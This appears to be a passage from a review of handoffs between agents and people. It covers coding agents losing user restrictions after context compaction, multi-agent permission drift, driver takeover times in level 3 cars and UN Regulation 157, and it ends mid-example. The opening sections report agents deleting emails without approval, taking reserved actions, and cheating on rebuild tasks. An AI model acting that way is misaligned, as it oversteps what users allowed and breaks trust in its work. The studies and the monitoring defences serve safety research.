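Restrictions are also lost by accident. In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) asked coding agents to rebuild existing programs under three rules: no copying the original, no internet access, and no wrapping the original in new code. The rules appeared only at the start, so after compaction the agent knew them only if its summary repeated them. On average, the summary was missing about one of the three rules after the first compaction and about two after the tenth,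 even though the agent was instructed to include constraints.

Models also differed in how many rules they left out, with Claude Opus 4.6 omitting an average of 0.5 per summary and GPT-5.3-Codex omitting 2.7. However, Salle and colleagues could not attribute the cheating to the missing rules, because the agents that cheated had started cheating before the first compaction.

Salle and colleagues also examined 44 real coding sessions containing 269 instructions from users. The summaries lost 6.2% of the instructions about what to build but 36.8% of those about what to leave alone. They suspect that a model writing a summary keeps what it needs to continue the task, and it can continue without the restrictions, though not correctly. An agent can also rediscover a half-built feature by reading the files, but it can't tell from them which ones it was told not to touch.

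In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) recreated Yue's accident with a smaller model, gpt-oss-120b. In 100 sessions, the agent never deleted emails before compaction, but in 30 it deleted some without approval afterwards. In 28 of those 30, the summary had left out the instruction to wait. When the user repeated the instruction straight after compaction, the agent still deleted emails in 13 sessions. In at least one session, the summary had changed the task from suggesting deletions to making them, which may be why a reminder was not always enough.

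In a larger test by Wang, Zhang and colleagues, summaries kept only 17% of the restrictions inserted into long records, compared with 81% of the instructions in Salle and colleagues' real sessions. Wang, Zhang and colleagues used mostly smaller models, and they built some of the records by joining unrelated conversations, so a restriction from the beginning may have looked irrelevant by the end. But the summaries also kept at most 28.6% of the restrictions that occurred naturally in coding tasks, so the artificial records cannot fully explain the losses.

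In one study, extracting the user's restrictions separately and attaching them to each summary preserved more than 90% of them. *Governance Decay* (2026) proposes a similar method called constraint pinning.

The wording of a restriction also affects whether the receiver obeys it. *Facts Without Rules* (Wang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) tested notes containing private facts, such as a medical appointment that only a scheduler should know about. With no rule attached, GPT-5-mini revealed the fact to the wrong audience in 44 of 48 cases. Adding "use discretion" reduced the count only to 35, while explicitly stating that the fact was confidential reduced it to 2. A field listing who was allowed to see each fact reduced the count to zero, but deliberately wrong lists brought it back to 44.

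### When permission passes through several agents

Restrictions are also at risk when a lead agent delegates parts of a task rather than handing it off, because the agents that act still depend on the lead's account of what the user allowed. *MasDrift* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 600 office tasks in which the user reserved certain actions for later approval and nobody tried to trick the agents. For instance, an agent might have to draft a referral letter while the tool for faxing it was also available.

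A single agent took a reserved action in 1% of tasks or fewer. The average was 2.7% with one level of supervision above the agents doing the work, and 19.8% with three levels. When a restriction was lost, more than 70% of the time it was lost the first time one agent passed the work to another. The extra levels mostly gave agents more opportunities to take a reserved action after the restriction had already been lost.

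Teams with a strong lead and cheaper workers took reserved actions more often than teams built from a single model. The rate was 1.0% of tasks for teams made up entirely of GPT-5.6 Sol and about 9% for teams of the much weaker GPT-5.4 Nano. When Sol led and Nano did the work, it was 24.9%, which testing each model on its own would not have revealed. Sol often left the restriction out of its instructions, and Sol workers held back anyway, but Nano workers did not.

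Xu and colleagues compared two defences. In the first, each agent passed a list of permissions to the next and could narrow it but not widen it. This stopped every reserved action, but agents narrowed the list too far because they could not foresee what later work would need. In the worst case, it blocked 54.5% of the necessary actions that agents attempted. In the second, a separate monitor derived rules from the user's request and checked every action against them. It let some reserved actions through but blocked no more than 3.5% of necessary ones, and it lowered the share of tasks completed by an average of only 1.6 percentage points. A permission check works better when it is based on the user's request than when it is based on permissions passed between agents.

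Even a check based on the original request can fail if the software misreads the request. In *Signed but Not Safe*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had a model copy each requirement from the user's request and rewrite it as a condition that ordinary software could test. With Qwen3-8B, a small model, this reduced the share of decisions that broke a requirement from 56.2% to 14.6%. The share of correct decisions hardly changed, because the system mostly refused to decide instead. With each of two other small models, this method let through violations in three more of the 36 tasks than an unchecked structured note did.

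These lists have the same weakness as Deng and colleagues' contracts, because a check cannot enforce a requirement that the list omits. When Chen, Zhu and colleagues gave the Qwen3-8B team a correct list, no decision that broke a requirement passed the check, and the share of correct decisions rose from 43.8% to 60.4%.

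## Giving a driver enough time to take over

In a level 3 car, the person in the driver's seat may do something else until the car alerts them to take over. The car's designers have to decide how early to give that alert because the driver, unlike a coding agent that can take as long as it needs to read unchanging files, has only seconds to take over while the situation keeps changing.

### From the system's limit to the driver's first input

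Suppose a level 3 car is travelling on a motorway at 130 km/h while its driver reads messages on a phone. The car detects that the lane markings end ahead, and it can't steer without them. It issues a takeover request, typically a sound and a message on a display, and may start to slow down.

The driver has to notice the signal, put down the phone, look at the road, and get both hands to the wheel and a foot to the pedals. At the same time, the driver has to work out what is wrong and decide whether to brake, steer or stay in lane. Takeover time ends with the first deliberate input, which normally switches off the automation.

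The time budget is how long the car will take to reach its limit if it keeps its present speed and lane. Liang and colleagues define the takeover buffer as the time budget minus the takeover time. A driver who takes over three seconds into a seven-second budget has a four-second buffer in which to change lanes or stop.

### When the clock stops

The standard ISO 21959 defines takeover time as the interval from the request to the start of manual driving, but researchers interpret that start in two ways. Some measure to the first physical sign of readiness, such as putting a hand on the wheel or pressing a button. Others measure to the first conscious control input, usually turning the steering wheel more than 2 degrees or pressing the brake pedal beyond 10%.

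The choice of which response to time can change a study's conclusions. Liang and colleagues cite two experiments in which drivers took about the same time to get physically ready in different situations, perhaps because reaching for the wheel is close to a reflex. A researcher who times that movement might conclude that heavy traffic doesn't slow drivers down, while another who times the first deliberate input in the same experiment finds that it does.

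Researchers also start timing the takeover at different moments. In some experiments, the driver gets no takeover request and has to notice the hazard unaided. In others, the hazard is visible before the request, so nobody can tell whether the driver responded to the hazard or the request.

In *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019) excluded 16 publications and other records with this second problem, and 18 more that defined takeover time differently or unclearly. They still counted braking, steering and button presses alike, so their averages partly mix the two interpretations. Neither interpretation captures when the driver understands the traffic, and a startled driver may brake before looking.

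### What 129 studies found

Zhang and colleagues collected 520 average takeover times from 129 studies with 4,556 participants. Those averages ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with a mean of 2.72 seconds. Nearly all the studies used driving simulators, and only five used a real car.

Zhang and colleagues looked at experiments that changed one condition and held the others constant, to see what makes drivers take over faster or slower. The table gives the average difference for each condition.

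| Change in conditions | Effect on mean takeover time | Five or fewer studies? |
|---|---|---|
| Long time budget instead of a short one | +1.35 s | No |
| Using a handheld device | +1.33 s | No |
| Eyes closed instead of alert with no other task | +1.19 s | Yes |
| Other traffic instead of an empty road | +0.49 s | Yes |
| Hands-free visual task instead of no task | +0.29 s | No |
| Being able to anticipate the request | −0.54 s | Yes |
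| Takeover request instead of no request | −0.58 s | No |
| Second takeover instead of the first | −1.00 s | No |
| Sound or vibration instead of a visual signal only | −1.41 s | Yes |

The first row makes the others harder to interpret. Drivers who have more time take longer, so takeover time partly measures how much they feel they need to hurry. The same pattern appears across experiments. The average takeover time was 2.25 seconds in urgent situations, most of which left eight seconds or less before a collision, and 3.95 seconds when there was no foreseeable collision or at least 15 seconds to avoid one. The longest average in the collection, 19.79 seconds, came from an experiment with a 60-second countdown. Those drivers presumably could have responded sooner but saw no reason to. Zhang and colleagues recommend that future work separate drivers' ability to take over from their motivation.

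Urgent situations produced 60% of the averages that Zhang and colleagues could classify, so the 2.72-second figure mostly describes people trying to avoid a crash. Many real requests would be routine, such as when the car is approaching its motorway exit. Eriksson and Stanton (2017) studied non-urgent takeovers in a simulator and found that drivers took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds. They also reviewed 25 earlier studies, in which the average was 2.96 seconds.

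Holding a device delays a takeover much more than looking at one. A visual task such as watching a film added only 0.29 seconds when the driver's hands were free, while a handheld device added 1.33 seconds, probably because the driver has to put it down. This is a reason to let drivers watch the car's own screen, which the car can also switch off when the driver has to take over. The large advantage of sound and vibration also makes sense, since a driver who is reading may not see a dashboard light.

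Because drivers get faster with practice, experiments may underestimate how long they need to take over on the road. Participants know that a request is coming, and many experience several in one session. Someone who owns a level 3 car might go weeks without one, so the time for a first takeover is probably a better guide than the average over a session.

Zhang and colleagues found no consistent effect of age. In one of the experiments that Liang and colleagues summarise, young drivers with no other task took longer in dense traffic (3.52 seconds) than on a quiet road (2.58 seconds).

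Records from real cars show faster responses. Across 1,143 takeovers reported by four manufacturers, Liang and colleagues calculate an average of 1.14 seconds, with individual manufacturers' averages ranging from 0.83 to 3.10 seconds. They treat the difference as a warning about applying simulator results to real roads. But the people in those cars were probably test drivers paid to watch the road, so the records are weak evidence of how quickly an owner reading a phone would respond.

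### The drivers behind the average

A car that allowed exactly the average takeover time would give a large share of its drivers too little time. Even the longest average in the collected studies would be too short for some drivers. Takeover times are skewed to the right, with most drivers responding fairly quickly and a minority taking far longer. The mean and the standard deviation rose together across the studies (a correlation of 0.82), so conditions that slow the average driver also tend to make takeover times vary more between drivers.

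An invented example shows how much this matters. Suppose takeover times follow a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the time has the familiar bell shape, with a median of 4 seconds and a log standard deviation of 0.6. The mean is then 4.8 seconds. The share of drivers who need more than 10 seconds is

P(T > 10) = 1 − Φ((ln 10 − ln 4) ÷ 0.6) = 1 − Φ(1.53) ≈ 6%

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With a seven-second budget, about 18% of drivers would not have responded in time. To reduce the share to 1%, the car would have to allow about 16 seconds.

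At 130 km/h, a car travels 98 metres in 2.72 seconds, 361 metres in 10 seconds and 578 metres in 16 seconds. The car must therefore detect a problem from hundreds of metres farther away to give even the slowest few per cent of drivers enough time, and that may be beyond the range of its sensors.

The result depends heavily on the assumed spread. Zhang and colleagues found that the mean was about 1.12 times the median in 14 studies that reported both. For a lognormal distribution, that corresponds to a log standard deviation of about 0.48, which would make the share above 10 seconds 3% instead of 6%. Nobody can estimate such a share reliably from averages alone, so experiments would be more useful to designers if researchers reported the slowest 5% or 1% of responses.

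### How much time is enough?

In experiments, researchers have most often given distracted drivers seven seconds to take over. The experiment that made this figure popular also found that drivers given seven seconds had poor awareness of the situation, and Eriksson and Stanton doubted that this would be enough time for most drivers in practice.

Liang and colleagues reviewed 100 articles and listed 11 experiments that led to a recommended time budget, ranging from 5 to 15 seconds. The recommendations vary partly because some researchers looked for the shortest safe budget while others asked drivers what they preferred. The suitable budget also depends on speed. One study found that seven seconds was suitable between 100 and 130 km/h but too long at 80 km/h.

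Eight of the 11 studies recommended the longest time budget they had tested, or a longer one. Two of those eight had tested only one budget. Such experiments can show that a budget is too short, but not where extra time stops helping.

Liang and colleagues nevertheless propose that outcomes follow an inverted U as the time budget grows. When the budget is very short, drivers overreact or crash. Outcomes improve as the budget grows beyond the takeover time, reach a peak, and then decline slowly. They expect safety to level off after the peak, with most of the decline in comfort and efficiency. They describe the relationship as qualitative and sketch the curve without fitted numbers.

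Asking drivers to take over long in advance might also reduce safety if they see no hazard, assume the request is a false alarm and ignore it. Liang and colleagues cite Huang and Pitts (2022) for this risk, but according to their table, that experiment compared time budgets of only four and seven seconds, so it did not test very early requests.

Some direct evidence suggests that drivers can be given too much time to take over. In one experiment, drivers were less satisfied with nine seconds than with seven, and they paid more attention to their other task when they had nine. But older drivers in another study preferred 45 seconds to 15. The best amount of time apparently differs between people, and the evidence that too much time is dangerous is much weaker than the evidence that too little is.

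### Budgets that adapt to the driver

Because no single budget suits everyone, Liang and colleagues suggest calculating one for each takeover:

time budget = predicted takeover time + takeover buffer

The car would predict the takeover time from the traffic, the driver's posture and gaze, and perhaps the driver's past behaviour. It would then add a buffer to allow for prediction errors and to give the driver time to act after the first input. If the car predicts four seconds for a driver holding a phone and adds a six-second buffer, it has to request a takeover ten seconds before it reaches its limit.

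Liang and colleagues subtracted takeover times from the recommended time budgets in their list and found an average buffer of 6.0 seconds, more than twice the average takeover time of 2.65 seconds. Most of those recommendations were the longest budgets tested, so the buffer partly reflects which budgets researchers chose to test.

*Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025) examined the buffer in a simulator. Each of 57 drivers took over nine times at 100 km/h, with three levels of traffic and three versions of a memory task. In this task, drivers tracked a blue box on a screen and pressed a button when its position matched an earlier one. The takeover request always came seven seconds before the car would reach a collision blocking the lane.

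Buffers of about five to six seconds were associated with the best safety and comfort. But the budget never changed, so only drivers who responded within one to two seconds had buffers that long. The finding may therefore mean that drivers who respond quickly also handle the rest of the manoeuvre well. It doesn't show that drivers who respond slowly would do as well if the car added six seconds. In an earlier experiment that gave drivers buffers of three, four, five and six seconds, they preferred four.

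The effect of traffic in the simulator is easier to interpret because the researchers controlled the traffic. With the same time budget, drivers in denser traffic braked harder, came closer to a collision and felt they had less time. The memory task also brought drivers closer to a collision, but did not significantly change whether they thought they had enough time. Drivers may therefore misjudge how much a distraction affects their driving, which is a problem for a method that relies on their preferences.

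Liang and colleagues compared their formula with the fixed seven seconds by checking which came closer to the time drivers said they wanted, but nobody drove with an adaptive time budget. Each stretch of automated driving lasted only 30 to 60 seconds before the takeover request, too short for much of the out-of-the-loop effect to develop.

The formula has two further difficulties. First, drivers respond more slowly when they have more time, so the time budget changes the takeover time the car must predict. Second, the car can choose the budget only for limits it can predict well in advance, such as a motorway exit. If a lorry sheds its load ahead, the distance at which the sensors detect the load sets the budget. For surprises like this, the car can only keep the driver reasonably ready at all times, or cope by itself until the driver responds.

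### What the United Nations regulation requires

The rules for approving level 3 systems combine both approaches. *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) covers systems that keep a car in its lane on roads that ban pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between opposing traffic. The original version limited these systems to 60 km/h. The version that came into force in January 2023 allows up to 130 km/h, but a system that drives faster than 60 km/h must be able to change lanes by itself to reach a safer place to stop.

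The car must keep checking that the driver is available. It must have detected at least two separate signs in the last 30 seconds, such as a blink, a deliberate head movement or an input to the controls. If it hasn't, it must warn the driver immediately and issue a transition demand, the regulation's term for a takeover request, within 15 seconds of starting the warning. It must also issue a transition demand if the driver unbuckles the seat belt or leaves the seat for more than a second.

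After a transition demand, events follow a fixed order:

- **At once:** The car gives a visual signal together with a sound, a vibration or both. It switches off whatever the driver was watching on its built-in screens.
- **Within 4 seconds:** The car makes the warning stronger and adds a physical signal, such as a vibration, unless it is stationary.
- **Until the driver responds:** The car goes on driving. It may slow down, but it may not stop unless the situation requires it.
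- **After 10 seconds at the earliest:** If the driver has not responded, the car begins a minimum risk manoeuvre. It turns on the hazard lights and brakes to a standstill, normally at no more than 4 m/s², in the safest place it can reach.

The driver can still take over during the manoeuvre by putting a hand on the wheel, but the car must also confirm that the driver is attentive, for example by checking that they are looking mainly at the road. Strong steering, or braking while holding the wheel, also switches the system off. After a completed manoeuvre, the driver can't use the system again until they restart the engine.

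For an event known in advance, such as a motorway exit, the car must issue the takeover demand early enough to stop before reaching it even if the driver never responds. At 130 km/h, the car covers 361 metres in the 10 seconds after the demand. Braking at 4 m/s² then takes another 9 seconds and 163 metres, so the demand must come at least 524 metres before the exit. At 60 km/h, about 200 metres would be enough.

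This changes what happens to the slow drivers in the invented example. About 6% would not have responded after 10 seconds, and their cars would start to brake. Only about 0.5% would still not have responded after 19 seconds, when their cars came to a standstill. A slow response would usually lead to a car braking on a motorway, which is dangerous but far better than a car with nobody in control.

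It also limits what the simulator studies can show about approved cars. In a typical experiment, the car will hit an obstacle unless the driver acts within the time budget. The regulation requires the system to stop behind a stationary vehicle or a blocked lane, and to brake as hard as necessary if a collision is imminent. The driver's speed matters most when the system fails. After a severe failure, the car may start the minimum risk manoeuvre immediately and may no longer be able to meet the other requirements.

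The 10 seconds are a minimum waiting time, not a finding about how long drivers need. Mercedes also gave its drivers 10 seconds, according to Liang and colleagues' simulator paper. The rules may have changed since 2023, as a Council of the EU document lists Regulation 157 among those the UN's vehicle forum could amend in June 2026.

### Few level 3 cars to buy

Private buyers have almost no opportunity to test any of this. In February 2026, heise online's *BMW removes Level 3 from 7 Series* described BMW and Mercedes as the only companies offering level 3, and both were withdrawing it. BMW's system worked only on motorways at up to 60 km/h and cost €6,000, according to electrive's *Following Mercedes, BMW also abandons Level 3 automated driving* (2026). BMW planned to replace it in the 7 Series in April with a level 2 system that works at up to 130 km/h and costs €1,450 in another BMW model.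 Mercedes has shelved its level 3 system, which worked at up to 95 km/h, and now offers level 2 instead.

China approved its first two level 3 models in December 2025. One is a Changan saloon that drives itself in a single lane in congestion at up to 50 km/h, according to TechNode's *China grants market access to its first batch of L3 autonomous driving* (2025). The other is an Arcfox. Xinhua's *Chinese smart cars accelerate from test track to commercial competition* (2026) reports that a pilot fleet of this model had covered more than 150,000 km by mid-October 2026. The fleet runs on designated routes, including the expressway to Beijing's Daxing airport. *China, the Remaining Major Market for Level 3* (2026), by the consultancy TechInsights, describes the Chinese trials as tightly regulated validation exercises rather than commercial launches.

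No level 3 car therefore seems to be on general sale in late 2026, although owners of earlier BMW and Mercedes models may still use theirs. That could change in 2027 if Volkswagen meets its target. A mandatory Chinese safety standard takes effect in July 2027, according to AutoTechInsight's *Mainland China issues mandatory safety standard for Level 3 and 4*. General Motors plans to use the 2028 Cadillac Escalade IQ to introduce a system that lets drivers take their eyes off the road, according to Walford's (2026) *Autonomous Hands-Off Driving Coming to GM 1st to 2028 Cadillac Escalade IQ*.

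Cost and limited usefulness explain much of the retreat, and TechInsights also mentions liability. A level 3 car has to handle every situation for at least 10 seconds and then stop safely, yet its driver still can't go to sleep. Manufacturers avoid that requirement with level 2 by making the driver watch the road, but the driver then has no guaranteed warning. In the studies that Zhang and colleagues collected, drivers responded in 2.14 seconds on average with level 2 systems and 2.80 seconds at higher levels, so constant supervision seems to save only about two-thirds of a second.

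### Remote help for driverless taxis

According to TechInsights, the other direction manufacturers are taking is level 4, at which the car never depends on a person to take over within its permitted area and conditions. In June 2026, the UN's vehicle forum adopted the first global regulation for fully autonomous driving systems (UN News, *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, 2026).

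Driverless taxis sometimes need human help, for example when roadworks leave no obvious route. Waymo, which operates such taxis in the United States, said in 2024 that its cars can send a question to a remote worker, who sees the scene through the car's cameras and can suggest a path. The car's software stays in control throughout and can reject the suggestion.

This is closer to asking a colleague for advice than to a handoff, because responsibility for driving does not pass to the remote worker. It also removes most of the time pressure. A taxi that is unsure what to do can slow down or stop while it waits, so a worker who takes 20 seconds to understand the scene causes a delay and may annoy other motorists. In a level 3 car, 20 seconds is longer than the whole sequence from the transition demand to the emergency stop.

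A taxi that stops and waits can block a junction or an ambulance. The remote worker also starts with less information than a driver in the seat, who can feel the car's movement and look around. If remote staff steered the car, they would also need time to take over, and any delay in the connection would add to it. The car can avoid this by asking them a specific question instead, provided that it recognises that it needs help and asks about the right thing.

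## Judging the driving after control changes hands

A driver who takes over within a second may still take over badly. McDonald, Alambeigi and colleagues (2019), in *Toward Computational Simulations of Behavior During Automated Driving Takeovers*, point out that drivers prepare physically and mentally at the same time, and either preparation may finish last. A driver holding a sandwich may decide to steer left before putting it down, while a driver with free hands may swerve before noticing a car in the next lane.

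Recording only takeover times would miss nearly all of the effect that hands-free tasks, such as watching a mounted screen, have on driving. These tasks delay the takeover little or not at all. But in the studies that McDonald and colleagues reviewed, drivers who had been doing them then steered more sharply, strayed further from the centre of the lane, came closer to a collision and, in heavy traffic, crashed more often.

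Recovery can also last much longer than the takeover. In one experiment, the automation switched off when drivers had looked away from the road for 10 seconds. They took 10 to 15 seconds to resume control and about 40 seconds to steady it fully.

### What each measure misses

Researchers do not agree on how to measure the quality of a takeover. *Towards standardized metrics for measuring takeover performance in conditionally automated driving* (Cao, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 71 experiments with level 3 systems and found more than a dozen measures of quality. The most common, variation in lane position, appeared in only 19 of them.

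Time to collision is the gap to the vehicle ahead divided by the speed at which the gap is closing. A car 30 metres behind a lorry and closing at 10 metres per second has a time to collision of 3 seconds. The table sets out this measure and three others.

| Measure | What researchers record | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum time to collision | The lowest value during the takeover | It assumes that both vehicles keep their present speed. It has no value when the gap is not closing, so it overlooks a car following dangerously close at the same speed. |
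| Maximum braking | The strongest deceleration | It cannot separate a necessary emergency stop from an overreaction, and a driver who never notices the hazard scores well. |
| Lane position | How much the car's distance from the lane centre varies | It counts a deliberate swerve around an obstacle as poor control and ignores the gap ahead. |
| Crashes | The number or share of takeovers that end in one | Crashes are rare unless the test is severe, and a near miss counts as a success. |

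The measures can also conflict. In one experiment that McDonald and colleagues describe, drivers aged 60 to 79 braked more than drivers aged 19 to 28, which might look like worse control, but the older drivers had fewer collisions.

A driver may score badly after a takeover because they started late or because they made a poor decision. A driver who starts late faces a more urgent situation and has to brake harder, even if every later decision is right. McDonald and colleagues could not tell how much of the harm from secondary tasks came from delay and how much from poor choices. Researchers therefore need both the takeover time and the driving quality for each takeover, but they often report only the takeover time. *Takeover performance evaluation using driving simulation* (Soares, Lobo and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 36 simulator studies. All of them reported takeover times, but only nine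 reported times to collision and only eight reported crash figures.

### Takeovers on real roads

In *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, Wang and Zhou (2026) collected clips of 16,446 takeovers by 364 drivers of level 2 cars in a dataset called ADAS-TO. About two-thirds of the clips involve manufacturers' own systems, and the rest involve openpilot, an open-source driving assistant. Each clip covers the 10 seconds before and after the system disengaged.

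Drivers often switch these systems off for ordinary reasons, such as turning at a junction or stopping at a red light. Wang and Zhou removed these cases and analysed 6,206 takeovers in which the car was keeping its lane or following another vehicle. The sorting was imperfect, since team members who relabelled 325 clips without seeing the original labels matched them 79% of the time.

In 65.6% of the takeovers with braking or steering, the driver began to act before the system disengaged. Pressing the brake commonly switches the system off, so in those cases the press has to come first. The driver's action typically came only 0.08 seconds earlier, a gap small enough that delays in recording the signals could change the order. Still, the finding shows that disengagement is a poor marker for when a driver starts to respond.

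The danger often peaked after disengagement. The median of the lowest times to collision was 12.8 seconds in the five seconds before disengagement and 8.7 seconds in the five seconds after. In 2,031 takeovers, the car was closing on the vehicle ahead when the system disengaged, and in 78.5% of these the minimum time to collision was lower afterwards than before. In takeovers with braking, the average time to collision was lowest about 1.2 seconds after disengagement, but because this figure comes from an averaged curve, it does not measure how quickly a typical driver reacted.

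Few of these takeovers were emergencies. Of the 3,662 with a usable measurement at more than walking pace, the time to collision after the driver took over was below two seconds in 142 (4%). Wang and Zhou also reviewed 749 of the most critical cases by hand. In 43% of them, the car was closing rapidly on a vehicle in its path. In almost a third of those, the vehicle visible on the video was missing from the car's recorded data, appeared there late or did not match it.

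Among the 2,031 cases, the median conflict lasted 2.1 seconds before the car stopped closing on the vehicle ahead or regained its earlier time to collision. Wang and Zhou estimate that about a quarter of the conflicts lasted longer than five seconds. This estimate is rough because in 772 cases the recordings stopped tracking the vehicle ahead before the conflict ended.

### Did the handoff cause the danger?

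These drivers mostly chose to take over, most likely because the car was already getting too close. The 78.5% is therefore not evidence that handing control to a driver makes the next few seconds more dangerous.

Another part of the study supports this explanation. Wang and Zhou fitted an equation to how drivers braked after taking over, then used it to simulate what a human driver would have done while the system was still on. They compared the simulated driver with the real car using looming, which they define as the closing speed divided by the gap (the inverse of time to collision). The further the real car's looming exceeded the simulated driver's, the more likely a takeover became. An excess of 0.01 per second, roughly the difference between a time to collision of 10 seconds and one of 9.1, raised the odds of disengagement in the next quarter of a second by about 20%. Adding this excess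 to a model that already included the current looming improved its predictions only slightly.

Wang and Zhou's method of calculating the 78.5% also makes a high figure more likely. The second five-second window begins at disengagement. If time to collision is at its lowest so far and still falling at that moment, the case counts as worse afterwards, however well the driver then brakes.

A driver may even brake hard enough to avoid a crash while time to collision continues to fall. Wang and Zhou give its rate of change as

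rate of change = −1 + (gap × relative deceleration) ÷ closing speed²

so it starts to rise only when the relative deceleration exceeds the closing speed squared divided by the gap. For the car 30 metres behind the lorry and closing at 10 metres per second, that is 3.3 m/s². Half as much, 1.7 m/s², is just enough to avoid a collision if the lorry keeps its speed. A driver who brakes steadily at 2 m/s² will match the lorry's speed after five seconds with five metres to spare. Yet time to collision will fall from 3.0 to 2.2 seconds over the first 2.8 seconds, and the takeover will count among those that got worse.

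The study also does not show what would have happened if the driver had left the system on. In some cases the system might have braked in time, and in others the driver may have prevented a crash. Wang and Zhou acknowledge that they cannot determine this from their observations. The results are a good reason to keep measuring after disengagement, but they do not show that the handoff increased the danger.

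### What simulators add

A simulator can provide the missing comparison by presenting the same emergency to people who are driving themselves and to people who have to take over from automation. In the experiments that McDonald and colleagues reviewed, people taking over generally responded later and controlled the car less well, and in at least one experiment they crashed more often. These experiments are much better evidence than ADAS-TO that automation can make people drive worse after they take over, although the later response alone may explain the difference.

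The size of the effect on a real road is harder to judge. Soares and colleagues note that people perceive much less risk in a simulator. Researchers also choose how difficult the situation is, so a simulator crash rate depends on the test at least as much as on the drivers. Four of the eight studies with crash figures had no crashes, while in the other four up to 60% of drivers crashed. Simple experiments in basic simulators, with no secondary task, tended to produce faster takeovers and fewer crashes than more demanding ones.

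The two sources also cover different kinds of handoff. In most simulator studies, drivers receive a takeover request, often while busy with something else. The drivers in ADAS-TO were supposed to be watching the road and usually chose when to step in. The dataset includes only takeovers, not the hours driven without one, so it cannot show how often dangerous takeovers occur. It also cannot replace tests of level 3 cars, whose drivers may have looked away for much longer.

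### How drivers decide to brake

Evidence-accumulation models offer an explanation of why the response takes time to develop. In these models, signs of danger add up from moment to moment, and the driver brakes when the total reaches a threshold, rather than after a fixed delay or as soon as the car ahead looks too close. The main sign is looming, the apparent growth of the vehicle ahead as the driver gets closer to it. Brake lights and warnings can add to the total. Full models also include random variation and the time needed to see the hazard and move a foot.

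A simplified version shows what this implies. Suppose the closing speed is constant, the evidence grows at a rate equal to the looming, and the driver brakes when the total reaches *A*. If the time to collision is *T* at the start, the driver brakes after

t = T × (1 − e^(−A))

With *A* at 0.31, the driver brakes 27% of the way through every emergency, which is 1.1 seconds into one that began four seconds from a collision and 2.1 seconds into one that began eight seconds away. This matches the slope that McDonald and colleagues found across takeover experiments, in which each extra second of time budget added about 0.27 seconds to the takeover time. The model predicts that response times will grow in proportion to the time available, but it does not predict the value of *A*. If *A* differs between drivers, their response times will also spread out more as the average rises, as Zhang and colleagues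 observed.

The evidence that drivers need to act builds up more slowly in less urgent situations, so drivers who take longer when they have more time may not be choosing to respond slowly.

Records of real driving support the link with urgency. Markkula, Engström and colleagues (2016), in *A farewell to brake reaction times?*, examined 116 rear-end crashes and 241 near-crashes and found that braking depended strongly on looming. They did not fit an accumulation model to the data, so the result is stronger evidence for the importance of looming than for accumulation.

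Direct tests of the models have given mixed results. In *Knowing When to Move*, Bontje, van Waveren and colleagues (2026) reviewed 28 publications on decisions in traffic. Several comparisons favoured accumulation models over models with a fixed delay or a simple threshold. In one study of braking, an accumulation model fitted drivers' response times better than a looming threshold did, but an ordinary statistical regression fitted them better still. Another model braked too early behind stationary vehicles.

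Most of the publications that estimated the models' parameters pooled all their participants, so their estimates reveal little about the slowest drivers. Most also did not test the models on new data. The reviewers have a stake in the approach, since 23 of the 28 publications share an author with the review. They excluded studies of takeovers, so applying the models to handoffs still means extrapolating from ordinary driving.

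### Helping the driver after the transfer

If evidence-accumulation models are right, a driver who has just looked up from a phone has gathered little evidence about the road and may need help for several seconds after taking the wheel. One model of crashes and near-crashes fitted the data better when it gave looming (the apparent growth of an approaching object) less weight during glances away from the road. Other work suggests that mental distraction also slows the accumulation of evidence. A silent failure, in which the automation stops working without a takeover request, is even harder to handle because the driver has to recognise the danger from the road alone.

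A warning could speed this up by showing what is wrong as well as signaling that the driver must respond. McDonald and colleagues found that alerts describing the situation or recommending an action generally led to safer braking decisions, although their effect on takeover time varied. In one experiment, a display meant to help drivers blocked their view of the road and made them slower.

The car can also add to the driver's braking. Some cars already do this when a driver brakes too gently to avoid a crash, and Wang and Zhou suggest assessing whether it is needed throughout the seconds after disengagement. The car would have to predict whether the driver's braking will be sufficient. A falling time to collision would be a poor trigger, because it would make the car intervene even for the driver in the example, who was already braking enough.

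Wang and Zhou's equation for human braking suggests that such predictions are possible. When they supplied the real movements of the vehicle ahead, the equation's typical error in the gap over five seconds was 1.3 metres. When they had to predict those movements too, as a car would, the error rose to 1.8 metres. They did not test a braking system based on the equation, and they warn against treating the 1.2-second low point as a rule for when to intervene.

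### Which lessons apply to software agents

The reasons for measuring performance beyond the moment of transfer apply regardless of speed. A coding agent that takes over a half-finished repair may edit a file on its first turn, but this shows only that it has started, just as a driver's hand on the wheel does. In Min and colleagues' experiments, agents working from a summary kept repeating earlier actions for several steps, which a test that stopped at the first successful action would have missed.

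Slow cases deserve the same attention in both fields, because a median can hide them. Wang and Zhou report a median of 2.1 seconds, but about a quarter of conflicts lasted more than five. A median number of steps can likewise hide the few handoffs in which an agent spends hours reconstructing the context its predecessor had.

Researchers who study software agents can often copy the unfinished work and let one agent continue while another takes over the same work. ADAS-TO lacks this comparison because nobody can replay a near-crash on a motorway with the automation left on.

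The thresholds in seconds do not apply to coding agents, because a slow first action may be a sign of care. Response time still matters when the environment keeps changing, for example when an engineer takes over from an agent during a server failure.

Braking models are also a poor guide to how a receiver will notice a mistake, because they are built for dangers that become more obvious as they approach. A driver closing on a lorry sees it grow, but an agent about to send an unapproved summary may see no sign that anything is wrong.

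## Briefing a person who takes over from a software agent

A person who takes over from a software agent usually has more time than a driver taking over from an automated car, but reads far more slowly than a model. In KC and Budathoki's experiment, a model given the full trajectory typically received 87,000 characters, which would take a person about an hour to read at an ordinary 240 words a minute. Someone therefore has to decide what the person sees first.

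The person needs to know the goal, what the agent has done, what it tried without success, why it stopped, what can't be undone, and what decision the agent needs now. Most of these also belong in a note for a model. The decision matters more in a note for a person, because an agent often needs only one answer before it can continue.

### One stalled booking, two briefings

Suppose a user asks an agent to book a trip to a conference in Lisbon from 12 to 15 May. The hotel must be within walking distance of the venue, and the whole trip must cost less than £900. The agent books the flights but gets stuck on the hotel. A weak briefing might read:

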